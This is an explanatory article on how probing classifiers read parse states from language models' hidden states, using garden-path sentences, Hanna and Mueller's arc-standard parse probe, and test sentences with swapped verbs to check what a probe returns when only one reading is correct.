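# Testing language model probes on unambiguous sentences

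## Probes, language model probabilities and garden-path sentences

A probe, sometimes called a diagnostic classifier, is a small classifier that researchers train to identify a property of a text from a language model's internal states. The property can be a word's part of speech, the grammatical structure of a sentence, or the truth of a statement. Probes are appealing because they turn the model's internal states, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a human reader, into labels that people can understand.

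A probe returns an answer for every input, including inputs for which nobody knows the right answer. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, trained a probe for grammatical structure on newspaper text and then applied it to sentences that are ambiguous partway through. How far we can trust its answers on those sentences depends on how it behaves when only one answer can be correct.

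### Next-token prediction and hidden states

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Tokens are often whole words and sometimes fragments. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) gives the example of GPT-3, which splits "linguistics" into "ling", "u" and "istics". The model's predictions start at chance level. Over a vast amount of text, the training procedure compares each prediction with the token that followed, then adjusts the model's parameters so that the same context would produce a smaller error next time. The text has no labels for subjects or objects, so whatever the model learns about grammar comes from predicting tokens.

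A language model turns its input into a prediction through a stack of layers. Mistral-7B, an openly available model, has 32 of them. Each layer computes a vector (a long list of numbers) for every token, starting from the vectors of the layer below. A mechanism called attention lets the vector for one token draw on the vectors of others. A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In a model that processes text from left to right, a hidden state depends only on its own token and the tokens before it. The hidden state for "bill" in "After the politician signed the bill" is therefore the same whatever comes next.

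The model uses the last layer's hidden state to compute a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. It then rescales these scores into output probabilities, which add up to one.

### Garden-path sentences and surprisal

A sentence's dependency structure is a set of links between its words. In "The guitarist knew the song," the verb "knew" is the root. "Guitarist" depends on it as its subject, "song" as its object, and each "the" depends on its noun. Every word except the root depends on exactly one other word, called its head, so the links form a tree.

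Without the full stop, "The guitarist knew the song ..." could end there or continue "... was too long". If it continues, "the song" is the subject of a clause inside the sentence, as in "The guitarist knew that the song was too long." Linguists call this an NP/S ambiguity because the noun phrase (NP) could be either the object of the verb or the subject of an embedded clause (S, for sentential complement).

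"After the politician signed the bill ..." is similarly ambiguous. If a comma follows, "the bill" is the object of "signed". If "was" follows, "signed" has no object and "the bill" begins the main clause. This is called the NP/Z ambiguity, where Z stands for zero object.

Psycholinguists call sentences of both types garden-path sentences because a reader can adopt one analysis and then have to abandon it. The garden-path (GP) reading is the one a reader tends to adopt first, here the one with a direct object. The non-GP reading is the one that the rest of the sentence requires. In dependency terms, the only difference is that the GP reading has a direct link between the verb and the following noun.

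Adding "that" after "knew", or a comma after "signed", usually removes the ambiguity. Experimenters time readers on both versions. The garden-path effect is the extra time readers take on the ambiguous version from the disambiguating word onward.

The matching quantity for a language model is surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

$$\text{surprisal}(w) = -\log_2 P(w \mid \text{preceding words})$$

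A word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a word with probability 1/16 has 4 bits. According to surprisal theory, the effort of reading a word grows in proportion to its surprisal. Surprisal computed from language models correctly predicts that garden-path sentences slow readers down, but greatly underestimates by how much. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, measure this for a related construction, "The girl fed the lamb remained calm". Readers took over 300 milliseconds longer on the three critical words than in the unambiguous version. The surprisal of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, rose by about 4 bits, which at roughly 2 milliseconds per bit predicts a delay of only 8 milliseconds. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects*, fine-tuned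 GPT-2 on garden-path sentences and human reading times. The resulting models captured the slowdown on sentences they had not been trained on, which shows that the shortfall is not inherent to such models.

Surprisal has a limit that matters more here. It does not reveal which reading stands behind it. If a model weighs several readings $r$ of the text so far, the probability of the next word is an average over them:

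$$P(w \mid \text{text}) = \sum_r P(w \mid r, \text{text}) \, P(r \mid \text{text})$$

Suppose a language model gives "was" a probability of 1/16, and "was" is impossible on the GP reading. The non-GP reading could have a weight of 1/8, with "was" having a probability of 1/2 on that reading, or it could have a weight of 1/2, with "was" having a probability of 1/8. The output probability is the same in both cases, so measuring the weight of the reading requires looking inside the model, and a probe is the obvious tool for that.

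### How researchers train a probe

The language model is finished before probing starts, and it stays fixed throughout. A researcher runs labelled text through it, saves the hidden states from one layer and pairs each with its label: this vector belongs to a noun, that one to a verb. A classifier then learns to predict the label from the vector. The simplest kind is linear. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, give the form

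$$\hat{y} = \text{softmax}(W h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $W$ and $b$ are the parameters that training adjusts, and softmax turns raw scores into probabilities over the labels. Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers the probe gives on labelled text kept out of training.

A probe for grammatical structure needs labels from a treebank, a collection of sentences annotated with their structure. The probe Hanna and Mueller used takes the hidden states of two words and returns probabilities for three steps a parser could take: link the words in one direction, link them in the other, or move on without linking them.

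Probing developed around 2015. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to studies by Köhn and by Gupta and colleagues, who trained classifiers on fixed word vectors, and to work a year later on how much syntax a neural translation system had learned. Early authors interpreted good scores generously, as evidence of a representation's quality, of how readable the information in it was, or sometimes of how the model did its job. They often left these terms undefined.

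A probe score of 87.8 means little without a baseline, because classifiers can extract a good deal even from randomised networks. A flexible probe can also memorise its training labels, so later studies often report selectivity, the drop in accuracy when the labels are arbitrary. The score depends on the probing dataset as well as on the model, and Belinkov observed in 2021 that hardly anyone had studied how the dataset's size and make-up affect the result.

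### Decoding, representing and using

It takes different evidence to show that a property can be decoded from a model's hidden states, that the model represents the property, and that the model uses it. People are tempted to claim all three when a probe succeeds.

Decoding is the weakest claim, and the only one that held-out accuracy directly supports. It means that a classifier can predict the property from hidden states on text similar to the test text. Even then, the classifier may rely on a shortcut. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a probe that predicts a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Because many words almost always belong to one category, the probe may just be identifying the word, from which the category follows. Parse probes have other shortcuts. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla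 and colleagues, 2025) found that its probes linked two words more readily the closer together they were.

*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) proposes four conditions that are together sufficient for a model to represent a property: an internal state carries information about the property, the model can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman gives the example of a map of Toronto, which carries information about both the streets and the ink the printer had in stock. A traveller uses only the information about the streets, so for the traveller the map represents only the streets. Similarly, a probe with high accuracy could be detecting information that the model does not use.

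Yetman's conditions for representing information already include a causal role, so representing information is close to using it. The two are still worth distinguishing because a model can use information for one task and not another. Hanna and Mueller identified the internal components that drove next-word prediction in the model Gemma-2-2b on ambiguous sentences, many of them sensitive to subjects and objects. They then asked the model yes/no comprehension questions about complete garden-path sentences. It answered 83.3% correctly for NP/S and 70.9% for NP/Z, but the components behind those answers overlapped with the earlier set by 0% and 0.2%, so the syntactic information that mattered for prediction did little for comprehension.

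Testing whether a model uses the information a probe finds requires changing the hidden state and seeing whether the output changes. Belinkov describes two such experiments that support opposite conclusions. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust hidden states, which improved a model's subject-verb agreement on sentences designed to test it. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues erased properties that probes could read with high accuracy and found that the model's word prediction did not necessarily get much worse.

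A recent truth probe falls in between, because it picked up something the model uses, mixed with a lot that the model barely uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split the hidden states of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into thousands of components. They listed the 100 most aligned with the probe's weights and the 100 to which the model's True/False answer was most sensitive. Only 12 appeared on both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. Removing components that such lists shared flipped the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on the number removed. Removing components that only the probe favoured flipped about 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%.

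In *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) trained syntax probes on 32 models and compared the probes' accuracy with how reliably each model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a matching ungrammatical one. They found no statistically significant relationship across models over the benchmark as a whole.

Barez and colleagues approve of using probes to establish that information is present, to compare layers, and to generate hypotheses that an intervention can then test. They consider it misuse to conclude from a probe alone that a model relies on a property, or to infer from a probe's low accuracy that the property is absent.

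### From newspaper text to garden paths

A further problem affects even the modest claim about decoding. Hanna and Mueller trained their parse probe on Wall Street Journal articles from the Penn Treebank, and it scored well on articles they had set aside. They then gave it fragments such as "After the politician signed the bill", which stop just before the word that would settle the structure. The probe assigned some probability to both readings. They took this, together with separate evidence from the model's internal components, to mean that the model maintains both readings. Timkey and colleagues cite this conclusion as part of the evidence that language models can hold several analyses at once, which partly motivates their own experiment.

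But annotators can't say what the probe should have returned for that fragment, because both readings are still open. If the probe gives 70% to the link and 30% to no link, the hidden states may represent both readings in roughly that proportion. Or they may represent one reading much more strongly, and the probe decodes them badly because its training text contained few fragments like this one. Or the probe's output may reflect how often a noun in that position turned out to be an object in the Wall Street Journal.

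Held-out accuracy cannot separate these possibilities. It is an average over ordinary text, in which garden paths are rare. If one link in a thousand were of this type, a probe that got them all wrong would lose only a tenth of a percentage point. Accuracy also counts only the top answer, while the claim that a model holds two readings depends on the probability given to a lower-ranked one. A probe that always gave the correct step 51% and a wrong one 49% would have perfect accuracy, but its 49% would not be evidence of a second reading in the model.

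Probes lose accuracy on text that differs from their training data. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained theirs on web text and tested them on simple constructed sentences such as "The mouse quickly and silently moves". A distance of three words between subject and verb cut accuracy on that link by about 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) reports a similar failure in probes that grade the proficiency of language learners. On text from the same source as their training data, the probes' agreement with the true grades averaged 0.587, where 1 is perfect. On other collections, performance fell by 37.9%.

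Probes can also transfer well to unfamiliar sentences. The syntax probes of Agarwal and colleagues, which also learned from the Penn Treebank, scored in a comparable range on template-generated sentences. Transfer needs to be checked case by case, and the usual checks do not cover it. Barez and colleagues list six sensible methodological standards for probing studies, including control tasks, simple probes, causal tests and stability across random seeds and data splits. None of the six requires testing a probe on the kind of input it will later be used on.

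Such a test needs sentences that are as similar as possible to the ambiguous ones but have only one correct analysis. Hanna and Mueller wrote two such sentences for each ambiguous sentence in their set, one for each reading.

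## How a parse probe turns hidden states into probabilities

Hanna and Mueller used a retrained version of an existing parse probe. Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) built the original in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* to recover the structure of unfinished sentences from GPT-2. The probe imitates a single decision of a parser, an algorithm that builds a sentence's dependency tree step by step. It therefore returns probabilities of parser actions, which match the two readings of a garden-path sentence only approximately.

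### A parser with a stack and three actions

The parser follows a scheme called arc-standard, which Eisape and colleagues took from Nivre, in *Incrementality in Deterministic Dependency Parsing* (2004). It works through the sentence from left to right and keeps a stack, which is a list of the words that have no head yet. Only the two most recent entries are accessible. Call the top entry $s_1$ and the one beneath it $s_2$. At each step the parser takes one of three actions:

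- GEN brings in the next word and puts it on top of the stack.
- LEFT-ARC makes $s_2$ a dependent of $s_1$ and removes $s_2$ from the stack.
- RIGHT-ARC makes $s_1$ a dependent of $s_2$ and removes $s_1$ from the stack.

The stack starts with an artificial entry, ROOT, which ends up as the head of the main verb. The parser stops when the words have run out and only ROOT is left. Here is "the dog bit the vet", the example Eisape and colleagues use, worked through in full:

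| Step | Action | New link (head → dependent) | Stack afterwards (top on the right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GEN | | ROOT, the |
| 2 | GEN | | ROOT, the, dog |
| 3 | LEFT-ARC | dog → the | ROOT, dog |
| 4 | GEN | | ROOT, dog, bit |
| 5 | LEFT-ARC | bit → dog | ROOT, bit |
| 6 | GEN | | ROOT, bit, the |
| 7 | GEN | | ROOT, bit, the, vet |
| 8 | LEFT-ARC | vet → the | ROOT, bit, vet |
| 9 | RIGHT-ARC | bit → vet | ROOT, bit |
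| 10 | RIGHT-ARC | ROOT → bit | ROOT |

Five GEN actions bring in the five words, and five other actions each assign one word its head, for ten actions in total. The sequence of actions determines the tree, so a classifier that chooses the right action at every step can parse the sentence. The scheme cannot produce trees with crossing links, and Eisape and colleagues left such trees out of their data.

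### The two readings on the stack

In "After the politician signed the bill", once "the" has become a dependent of "bill", "bill" is on top of the stack, with "signed" beneath it. The parser was in the same position after step 8 above, with "vet" on top of "bit".

On the GP reading, "bill" is the object of "signed", so the parser can take RIGHT-ARC. On the non-GP reading, it has to leave "bill" on the stack and take GEN, so that "bill" can become the subject of a later word. "The guitarist knew the song" works the same way, with "song" above "knew" on the stack.

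GEN can be correct on both the GP and non-GP readings, so its probability is not the probability of the non-GP reading. RIGHT-ARC removes the noun from the stack, and after that nothing can depend on it. As Nivre points out, the parser in this scheme must find all of a word's dependents before linking the word to its head. One test sentence from Eisape and colleagues begins "Even though the band left the party that was raging". Here "party" is the object of "left", but "that was raging" depends on "party", so the correct action right after "party" is GEN.

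The hidden state for "party" cannot reflect "that was raging", so the best a probe can do is forecast. A perfectly calibrated one would return

$$P(\text{GEN}) = P(\text{no link}) + P(\text{link}) \times P(\text{noun has more dependents to come} \mid \text{link})$$

Suppose the GP reading should have a probability of 0.8, and a quarter of such objects go on to take a modifier. GEN should then get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, which is double the probability of the non-GP reading. Treating the GEN probability as the probability of the non-GP reading therefore overestimates the latter, even if nothing is wrong with the probe.

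Nivre's paper also describes a way to avoid this. In the arc-eager scheme, the parser links the noun to the verb as soon as both are available and keeps the noun on the stack, where it can still take modifiers. The parser can therefore link the noun before deciding whether the noun phrase is finished. Eisape and colleagues mention that arc-eager might be a better basis for a probe, but they built theirs on arc-standard, and Hanna and Mueller kept the arc-standard actions.

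### From two hidden states to three probabilities

The design that Hanna and Mueller adopted is called the MLP action probe. It takes the hidden states of the top two words on the stack, both from the same layer, and computes

$$P(a) \propto \exp\left(e_a^{\top}\, \text{MLP}([h_1, h_2]) + b_a\right)$$

The symbol $a$ stands for one of the three actions. The vectors $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the hidden states of $s_1$ and $s_2$, and the square brackets mean that they are joined end to end into one vector. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small neural network that turns this vector into a new one. It can combine the two hidden states in ways that a linear probe cannot.

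Each action has its own learned vector $e_a$. The probe multiplies this vector with the network's output, entry by entry, and adds up the results to score how well the pair of words fits that action. The learned bias $b_a$ raises or lowers an action's score by the same amount for every pair. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get probabilities that add up to one, the probe divides each of the three exponentials by their sum.

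If the scores are 2 for RIGHT-ARC, 1 for GEN and −1 for LEFT-ARC, the probabilities are 70.5%, 25.9% and 3.5%. An exponential is never zero, so even an impossible action gets some probability, but that probability is negligible if the action's score is far enough below the highest score.

The biases let the probe learn how common each action is. About half of all correct actions are GEN, so a probe that had learned nothing from the hidden states would do best to give GEN a probability of about 50% for every pair of words. A GEN probability near 50% therefore doesn't by itself show that the language model represents two readings of the sentence.

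### Two rival designs

Eisape and colleagues compared the MLP action probe with two others. Each of the three is based on a different guess about how a language model stores structure.

One rival grew out of a 2019 probe by Hewitt and Manning, which measures distances between words. It learns a matrix $B$ and defines

$$\delta_B(h_i, h_j) = \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert$$

Training makes the square of this quantity approximate the number of links between two words in the dependency tree. In "the dog bit the vet", one link separates "dog" from "bit", and three separate the first "the" from "vet". To recover a tree, the researcher takes the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total distance.

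Eisape and colleagues first ran this older probe on GPT-2. With GPT-2 XL, the largest version, the recovered distances had a correlation of 0.85 with the true ones. The correlation was the same for BERT-base, which has access to the whole sentence at once. They then looked at "Even though the band left the party", where the recovered tree linked "party" to "left". When they added "went", its hidden state was closer to that of "party" than the hidden state of "left" was, and the tree no longer linked "left" and "party".

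This neatly explains how a model could revise an analysis without changing its earlier hidden states, since a new vector can change which links are shortest. But the method has to join every word to the tree, so it cannot leave a word unattached until its head appears. It also produces distances, while a study of ambiguity needs probabilities.

The geometric action probe addresses both shortcomings by turning the distances into parser actions:

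$$P(\text{GEN}) = \sigma\left(\frac{\delta_B(h_1, h_2) - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the distance equals the threshold $\tau$, GEN gets 50%, and $\beta$ controls how sharply the probability changes on either side. Words far apart probably have no direct link, so a large distance favours GEN. The probe divides the remaining probability between the two arcs by estimating each word's depth in the tree, and makes the deeper word the dependent. If this design worked best, it would suggest that the model stores syntax as distances and depths.

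The no-stack action probe assumes much less. A recurrent network keeps a running summary of the actions so far, and the probe uses this summary to select which earlier hidden states to draw on. The probe's input does not specify which two words are at issue.

The MLP action probe lies between these two designs. It receives the right pair of words from the parser's stack but makes no assumption about how their hidden states encode the relation.

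### Scores on newspaper text

Eisape and colleagues trained the probes on the correct action sequences for sentences in the Penn Treebank. They trained each probe on both GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, except the no-stack probe, which they lacked the resources to train on the larger model. They then scored the probes on held-out sentences in two ways.

Action perplexity measures how much probability the probe gives the correct actions. It is 1 for a perfect probe and 3 for one that always gives each action a probability of one third. The unlabelled attachment score is the share of words with the right head in the probe's parse of the whole sentence. To find that parse, a search procedure followed several action sequences at once and kept the ten best after each word.

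The MLP action probe beat the geometric one. The no-stack probe had the best perplexity of the three but a worse attachment score than the MLP action probe. This may be because a parser builds on its own earlier mistakes, whereas perplexity is usually measured on each action given a correct history.

Eisape and colleagues concluded from these scores that the best current account of parsing in such models is based on a stack, though not necessarily on geometry. The scores only weakly support this conclusion, because the stack is part of the parsing algorithm around the probe. It supplies the probe with the two relevant words, which the no-stack probe has to identify without that help. The resulting advantage does not show that GPT-2 itself maintains a stack. Hanna and Mueller object that the probe presupposes a mechanism that the language model is unlikely to use.

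They adopted it anyway, because most other parse probes cannot handle left-to-right models and incomplete sentences. They retrained it on Pythia-70m, a small open model with six layers, and dropped the stack and the search. They apply it to the verb and the final noun of a fragment at each layer. The output is easy to read as a result, but later words in the sentence cannot correct it.

### Transitive and intransitive verbs

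To test the probes on an ambiguity, Eisape and colleagues took a set of NP/Z fragments from earlier work and varied the verb. "Even though the band left the party" is ambiguous, but in "Even though the band performed the party" they counted the verb as intransitive, which leaves only the non-GP reading. (English does allow "performed the song", so this item is unambiguous only because nobody performs a party.)

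They began with GPT-2's output probabilities. In both sizes of GPT-2, a continuation that fits the non-GP reading, such as "went on.", had a higher surprisal after "left" than after "performed", as expected, since "left" makes an object more likely. Continuations that fit the GP reading had the same surprisal after either verb, although "performed" should have made them less likely. For continuations that fit both readings or neither, surprisal hardly differed between the verbs.

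Eisape and colleagues also found the expected result with the MLP action probe. The two readings first differ on whether to link the noun to the verb. At that action, the probe favoured the non-garden-path reading when the verb was intransitive.

This test already used sentences with a known answer, but it was lenient. They reported how much the probe's surprisal at that action changed between the verbs. If the probability of the link had fallen from 90% after "left" to 80% after "performed", the change would have had the right sign, but the probe would still have been badly wrong about "performed". The comparison also had no verb that requires an object, so it could not show whether the probe favours the non-GP reading too strongly.

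In another test, they gave the probes complete sentences and measured the probability each probe assigned to a given parse, both when the ending fit that parse and when it fit the other reading. All three probes assigned the parse a lower probability with the wrong ending, and the MLP action probe showed the largest difference. Because GPT-2's hidden states for the shared opening are identical in both cases, the difference must come from the actions after the sentences diverge. The test therefore provides no evidence about the decision at the ambiguous noun, which Hanna and Mueller later measured.

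### Editing the hidden states

Eisape and colleagues also asked whether GPT-2 uses the information that the probes decode. They edited the hidden states to make a chosen parse more probable according to the probe, and then checked whether GPT-2's predictions followed. The edit consisted of many small steps of the form

$$\hat{h} = h + \epsilon\, \nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}(a \mid h)$$

Here $a$ is the chosen parse state, $\epsilon$ is a small step size, and the gradient $\nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}$ gives the direction in which changing $h$ raises the probe's probability fastest. For every fragment, they made one edit towards each reading at each layer and with each probe.

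The edits made with the MLP action probe worked as predicted in both sizes of GPT-2. Pushing the hidden states towards the non-GP reading made non-GP continuations more likely, and pushing them towards the GP reading made GP continuations more likely. The effect was clearest at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, where non-GP continuations became about eight times as likely on average. Eisape and colleagues also give this effect as 3 nats (units of the natural logarithm), but that would be a factor of about 20. A factor of eight is 2.1 nats, or exactly 3 bits, so they may have meant bits.

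Edits based on the other two probes did not shift GPT-2's predictions in the expected way, even though both probes had passed the test with complete sentences. They could decode something about syntax from the hidden states, but the directions they had learned apparently did not matter for GPT-2's predictions.

Eisape and colleagues describe the effects of the MLP action probe's edits as significant at many layers but small in absolute terms. The edits also had less interpretable effects on the continuations that fit both readings or neither, so they probably changed more than the choice between the readings. To guide the edits, Eisape and colleagues trained a separate copy of the probe used for the parsing scores. They trained this copy with 40% dropout on its inputs, blanking out a random 40% of each hidden state at every training step, because this made the edits more effective.

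### Which way LEFT-ARC points

In the table for "the dog bit the vet", the link from a verb to its object is a RIGHT-ARC. Hanna and Mueller's figures show it as a LEFT-ARC. Both can be correct, because the name depends on two conventions. If we write LEFT-ARC as $s_1 \rightarrow s_2$, its meaning for "signed the bill" depends on which word is $s_1$ and on what the arrow stands for:

| $s_1$ is | The arrow runs from | LEFT-ARC then means |
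|---|---|---|
| "bill" | head to dependent | "signed" depends on "bill" |
| "bill" | dependent to head | "bill" depends on "signed" |
| "signed" | head to dependent | "bill" depends on "signed" |
| "signed" | dependent to head | "signed" depends on "bill" |

Changing one of the two conventions reverses the label, but changing both leaves it the same. Eisape and colleagues, Nivre, and lecture slides from the University of Washington all use the convention in the top row. Under that convention, the object link in a garden-path fragment is RIGHT-ARC, and LEFT-ARC corresponds to neither reading. Nivre warns in a footnote that Yamada and Matsumoto used "left" and "right" the other way round for a similar parser in 2003, because they named each action after the position of the head.

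Hanna and Mueller's main text defines LEFT-ARC as the case where the first word is a dependent of the second. If the first word is "bill", the top of the stack, LEFT-ARC is the object link and belongs to the GP reading. Their figures are consistent with this, and they call RIGHT-ARC implausible. But one sentence in their appendix pairs LEFT-ARC with the non-GP reading. That sentence appears in both the December 2024 preprint and the version published at NAACL in 2025.

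The sentence was almost certainly meant to say "garden-path reading". Hanna and Mueller justify it by noting that the noun is on top of the stack, so arcs run opposite to how they look on the page. That could explain why a link pointing right on the page is called LEFT-ARC, but it cannot apply to the non-GP reading, which has no link between the two words to reverse.

Eisape and colleagues make a slip in their description of the geometric probe. They write that LEFT-ARC becomes more probable the deeper $s_2$ sits in the tree, but under their printed formula it becomes less probable.

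Unambiguous sentences show which label stands for the object link, regardless of how arc directions are defined. The verb needs an object in "After the politician rejected the bill" but cannot have one in "After the politician arrived the bill". The object label should therefore be the most probable one after "rejected", and GEN should be the most probable after "arrived". In Hanna and Mueller's results, the object label is LEFT-ARC. If LEFT-ARC had meant the non-GP reading, their probe would have been wrong about most sentences of both kinds.

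Neither of the other checks would expose a swapped label. On an ambiguous fragment, 70% for LEFT-ARC is equally believable whichever reading the label stands for. The attachment score would not change, because the parser uses the same internal codes in training and scoring, and mixing up a name later, in a figure or an appendix, does not affect them. The check with "rejected" and "arrived" works only if one verb requires an object and the other excludes it.

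## Building test sentences whose correct analysis is known

No answer that a parse probe gives for "After the politician signed the bill" can count as wrong, so we can't use that fragment to evaluate the probe. We can use the versions with "rejected" and "arrived" instead, because a probe can get those wrong.

### A probe that always gives the same answer

Suppose a broken probe gives the object link a probability of 0.6 and GEN 0.4 for every pair of words, whatever the hidden states contain. On 24 ambiguous fragments, it would give both readings substantial probability, with the GP reading slightly ahead, as it usually is for people. A researcher could conclude from this that the language model keeps both readings open, even though the probe would return the same probabilities for any text.

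Now the researcher adds 24 fragments that require the link and 24 that forbid it. Discrimination is the mean probability of the link on the items that require it, minus the mean on the items that forbid it:

$$D = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} p_i \; - \; \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{j \in F} p_j$$

Here $R$ is the set of items that require the link, $F$ is the set of items that forbid it, and $p_i$ is the probability the probe gives the link on item $i$. A perfect probe scores 1 − 0 = 1, and the constant probe scores 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A negative score means the probe has the two cases reversed or someone has swapped the labels.

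The four imaginary probes below all return 0.6 on ambiguous fragments:

| Probe | Ambiguous | Link required | Link forbidden | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Accurate | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Too low | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Too high | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

The last two probes have the same discrimination, but a score of 0.6 on an ambiguous fragment should be interpreted differently for each. The probe that runs too low returns 0.6 even when the link is certain, so the remaining 0.4 is no evidence of a second reading. The probe that runs too high returns almost 0.6 when the link is impossible, so its 0.6 is hardly evidence for the GP reading. Researchers should therefore report both means along with the difference.

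Hanna and Mueller wrote two comprehension questions for each sentence, one with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no". Pythia-70m scored exactly 50%, because it often gave the same answer whatever the question. If every correct answer had been "yes", a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%.

Baitalik and Datta (2026), in *Garden Path Recovery in Causal and Masked Language Models*, screened for the same problem in surprisal values. They ran seven models on 100 garden-path sentences and matched controls, and checked for suspiciously repeated values, which can come from a bug in the scoring. They excluded Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, which failed the check. This check would catch the constant probe above but not a probe that returns random numbers between 0.5 and 0.7, while measuring discrimination would catch both.

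### Three verbs for one sentence

Hanna and Mueller made their test items by swapping the verb. Their paper gives one example for each type of ambiguity:

| Type | Ambiguous | GP reading only | Non-GP reading only |
|---|---|---|---|
| NP/Z | After the politician **signed** the bill | rejected | arrived |
| NP/S | The guitarist **knew** the song | wrote | said |
| MV/RR | The woman **brought** the mail | moved | shown |

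MV/RR stands for main verb/reduced relative. "The woman brought the mail" can be a complete sentence with "brought" as its main verb. It can also be the start of "The woman brought the mail was happy", where somebody brought the mail to the woman and "brought the mail" is a relative clause with "who was" left out.

The ambiguous sentences come from a set that Arehalli, Dillon and Linzen published in 2022, with 24 sentences of each type. Two new versions of each sentence make 144 unambiguous items. The 2022 set is part of a larger benchmark with reading times from 2,000 people, which Huang, Arehalli and colleagues published in *Large-scale benchmark yields no evidence that language model surprisal explains syntactic disambiguation difficulty* (2024). Those readers did not see the versions with swapped verbs, which Hanna and Mueller wrote.

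Hanna and Mueller also gave every example the same number of tokens, with the same kind of word at each position. They needed this to average the effects of the model's internal components position by position in another analysis, but it also helps the probe test. "Bill" is the sixth word in all three NP/Z versions and always comes two words after the verb, so neither its position nor its distance from the verb can explain a difference in the probe's output. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that their probes relied on distance as a shortcut.

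The matching requires every word in the set to be a single token, which rules out verbs that the tokenizer splits, even if their grammar is suitable. It also requires writing the items by hand, which keeps the set small. With 24 items, one item can change a mean by up to 1/24, or about 0.04.

The MV/RR items cannot test the link between the verb and the final noun. "Mail" is an object of "brought" on both readings, so the link is correct in every version, and a probe could identify it every time without distinguishing the readings. The readings differ in how "woman" relates to the verb. "Woman" depends on "brought" as its subject if "brought" is the main verb, but "brought" depends on "woman" if it belongs to a relative clause. Hanna and Mueller applied their probe only to ambiguous sentences of the NP/Z and NP/S types. They had already dropped MV/RR for a different reason: the model gave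 low probabilities to both of the next tokens they used to tell the readings apart.

### Commas, "that" and relative clauses

Swapping the verb is only one way to remove an ambiguity. Each method changes something else as well:

| Change | Example | Reading left | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive verb | After the politician **rejected** the bill | GP | Different meaning and word frequency |
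| Intransitive verb | After the politician **arrived** the bill | Non-GP | The same, and the result reads oddly |
| Comma | After the politician signed**,** the bill | Non-GP | One more token between verb and noun |
| "That" | The guitarist knew **that** the song | Non-GP | One more token, which itself announces a clause |
| Full relative clause | The woman **who was** brought the mail | Non-GP | Two more tokens before the verb |
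| Another object | Before the recruiters could adapt **their strategies** the policy | Non-GP | A new noun phrase next to the verb |

Only the transitive verb makes the GP reading the correct one. A researcher who relies on the other methods can measure how much probability a probe gives to a forbidden link, but cannot calculate discrimination, because no item requires the link. A probe that returned 0.05 for everything would look excellent on such a test. Timkey and colleagues used materials with "who was", "that" and the comma, which suited their purpose because they needed a baseline for the extra difficulty of the ambiguous sentence, and one unambiguous version is enough for that.

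The methods also change different parts of the probe's input. In a left-to-right model, a comma after "signed" cannot affect the hidden state of "signed", so the probe receives the same vector for the verb as in the ambiguous fragment, and only the vector for "bill" can differ. The same is true of adding "that" after "knew". Swapping the verb changes both vectors. A probe that had learned only which verbs take objects could therefore do well on "rejected" and "arrived", but its output would not change when a comma was added after "signed".

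The words that settle a sentence's structure have to come before the noun being probed. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested whether a garden-path reading still influences a model after the sentence has ruled it out. One control sentence is "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods." The pronoun "it" makes "the deer" the object of "hunted", so the complete sentence has a known analysis. But "it" comes after "the deer", so the hidden states of "the deer" are identical to those in the garden-path sentence "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods".

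Ding trained a linear probe with such nouns as examples of objects and nouns after intransitive verbs as examples of subjects. On versions with a comma, the probe's accuracy was 96% to 99% in all seven models tested. This served Ding's purpose of finding out what role the noun's hidden states encode. It does not show that the probe can distinguish a definite object from a possible one, because every "object" in its training data was still ambiguous at the noun.

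Researchers can separate the effect of the ambiguity from the side effects by combining two methods. Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, did this with surprisal. One of their items begins "The child kicked in the chaos found". They made three more versions by replacing "kicked" with "forgotten", adding "who was" before the verb, and doing both. A model passes if each change on its own makes "found" less surprising, and if "who was" helps less after "forgotten" has replaced "kicked". "Forgotten" has already removed the ambiguity, so if "who was" helped just as much there, it would be making "found" more predictable for some unrelated reason. For NP/Z sentences, they changed the verb, added a comma, or did both.

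Ding uses the same logic to isolate the effect of a garden path on later text. Applied to a probe, with $P$ as the probability of the object link at "deer", the contrast is

$$\left(P_{\text{hunted}} - P_{\text{slept}}\right) - \left(P_{\text{hunted,}} - P_{\text{slept,}}\right)$$

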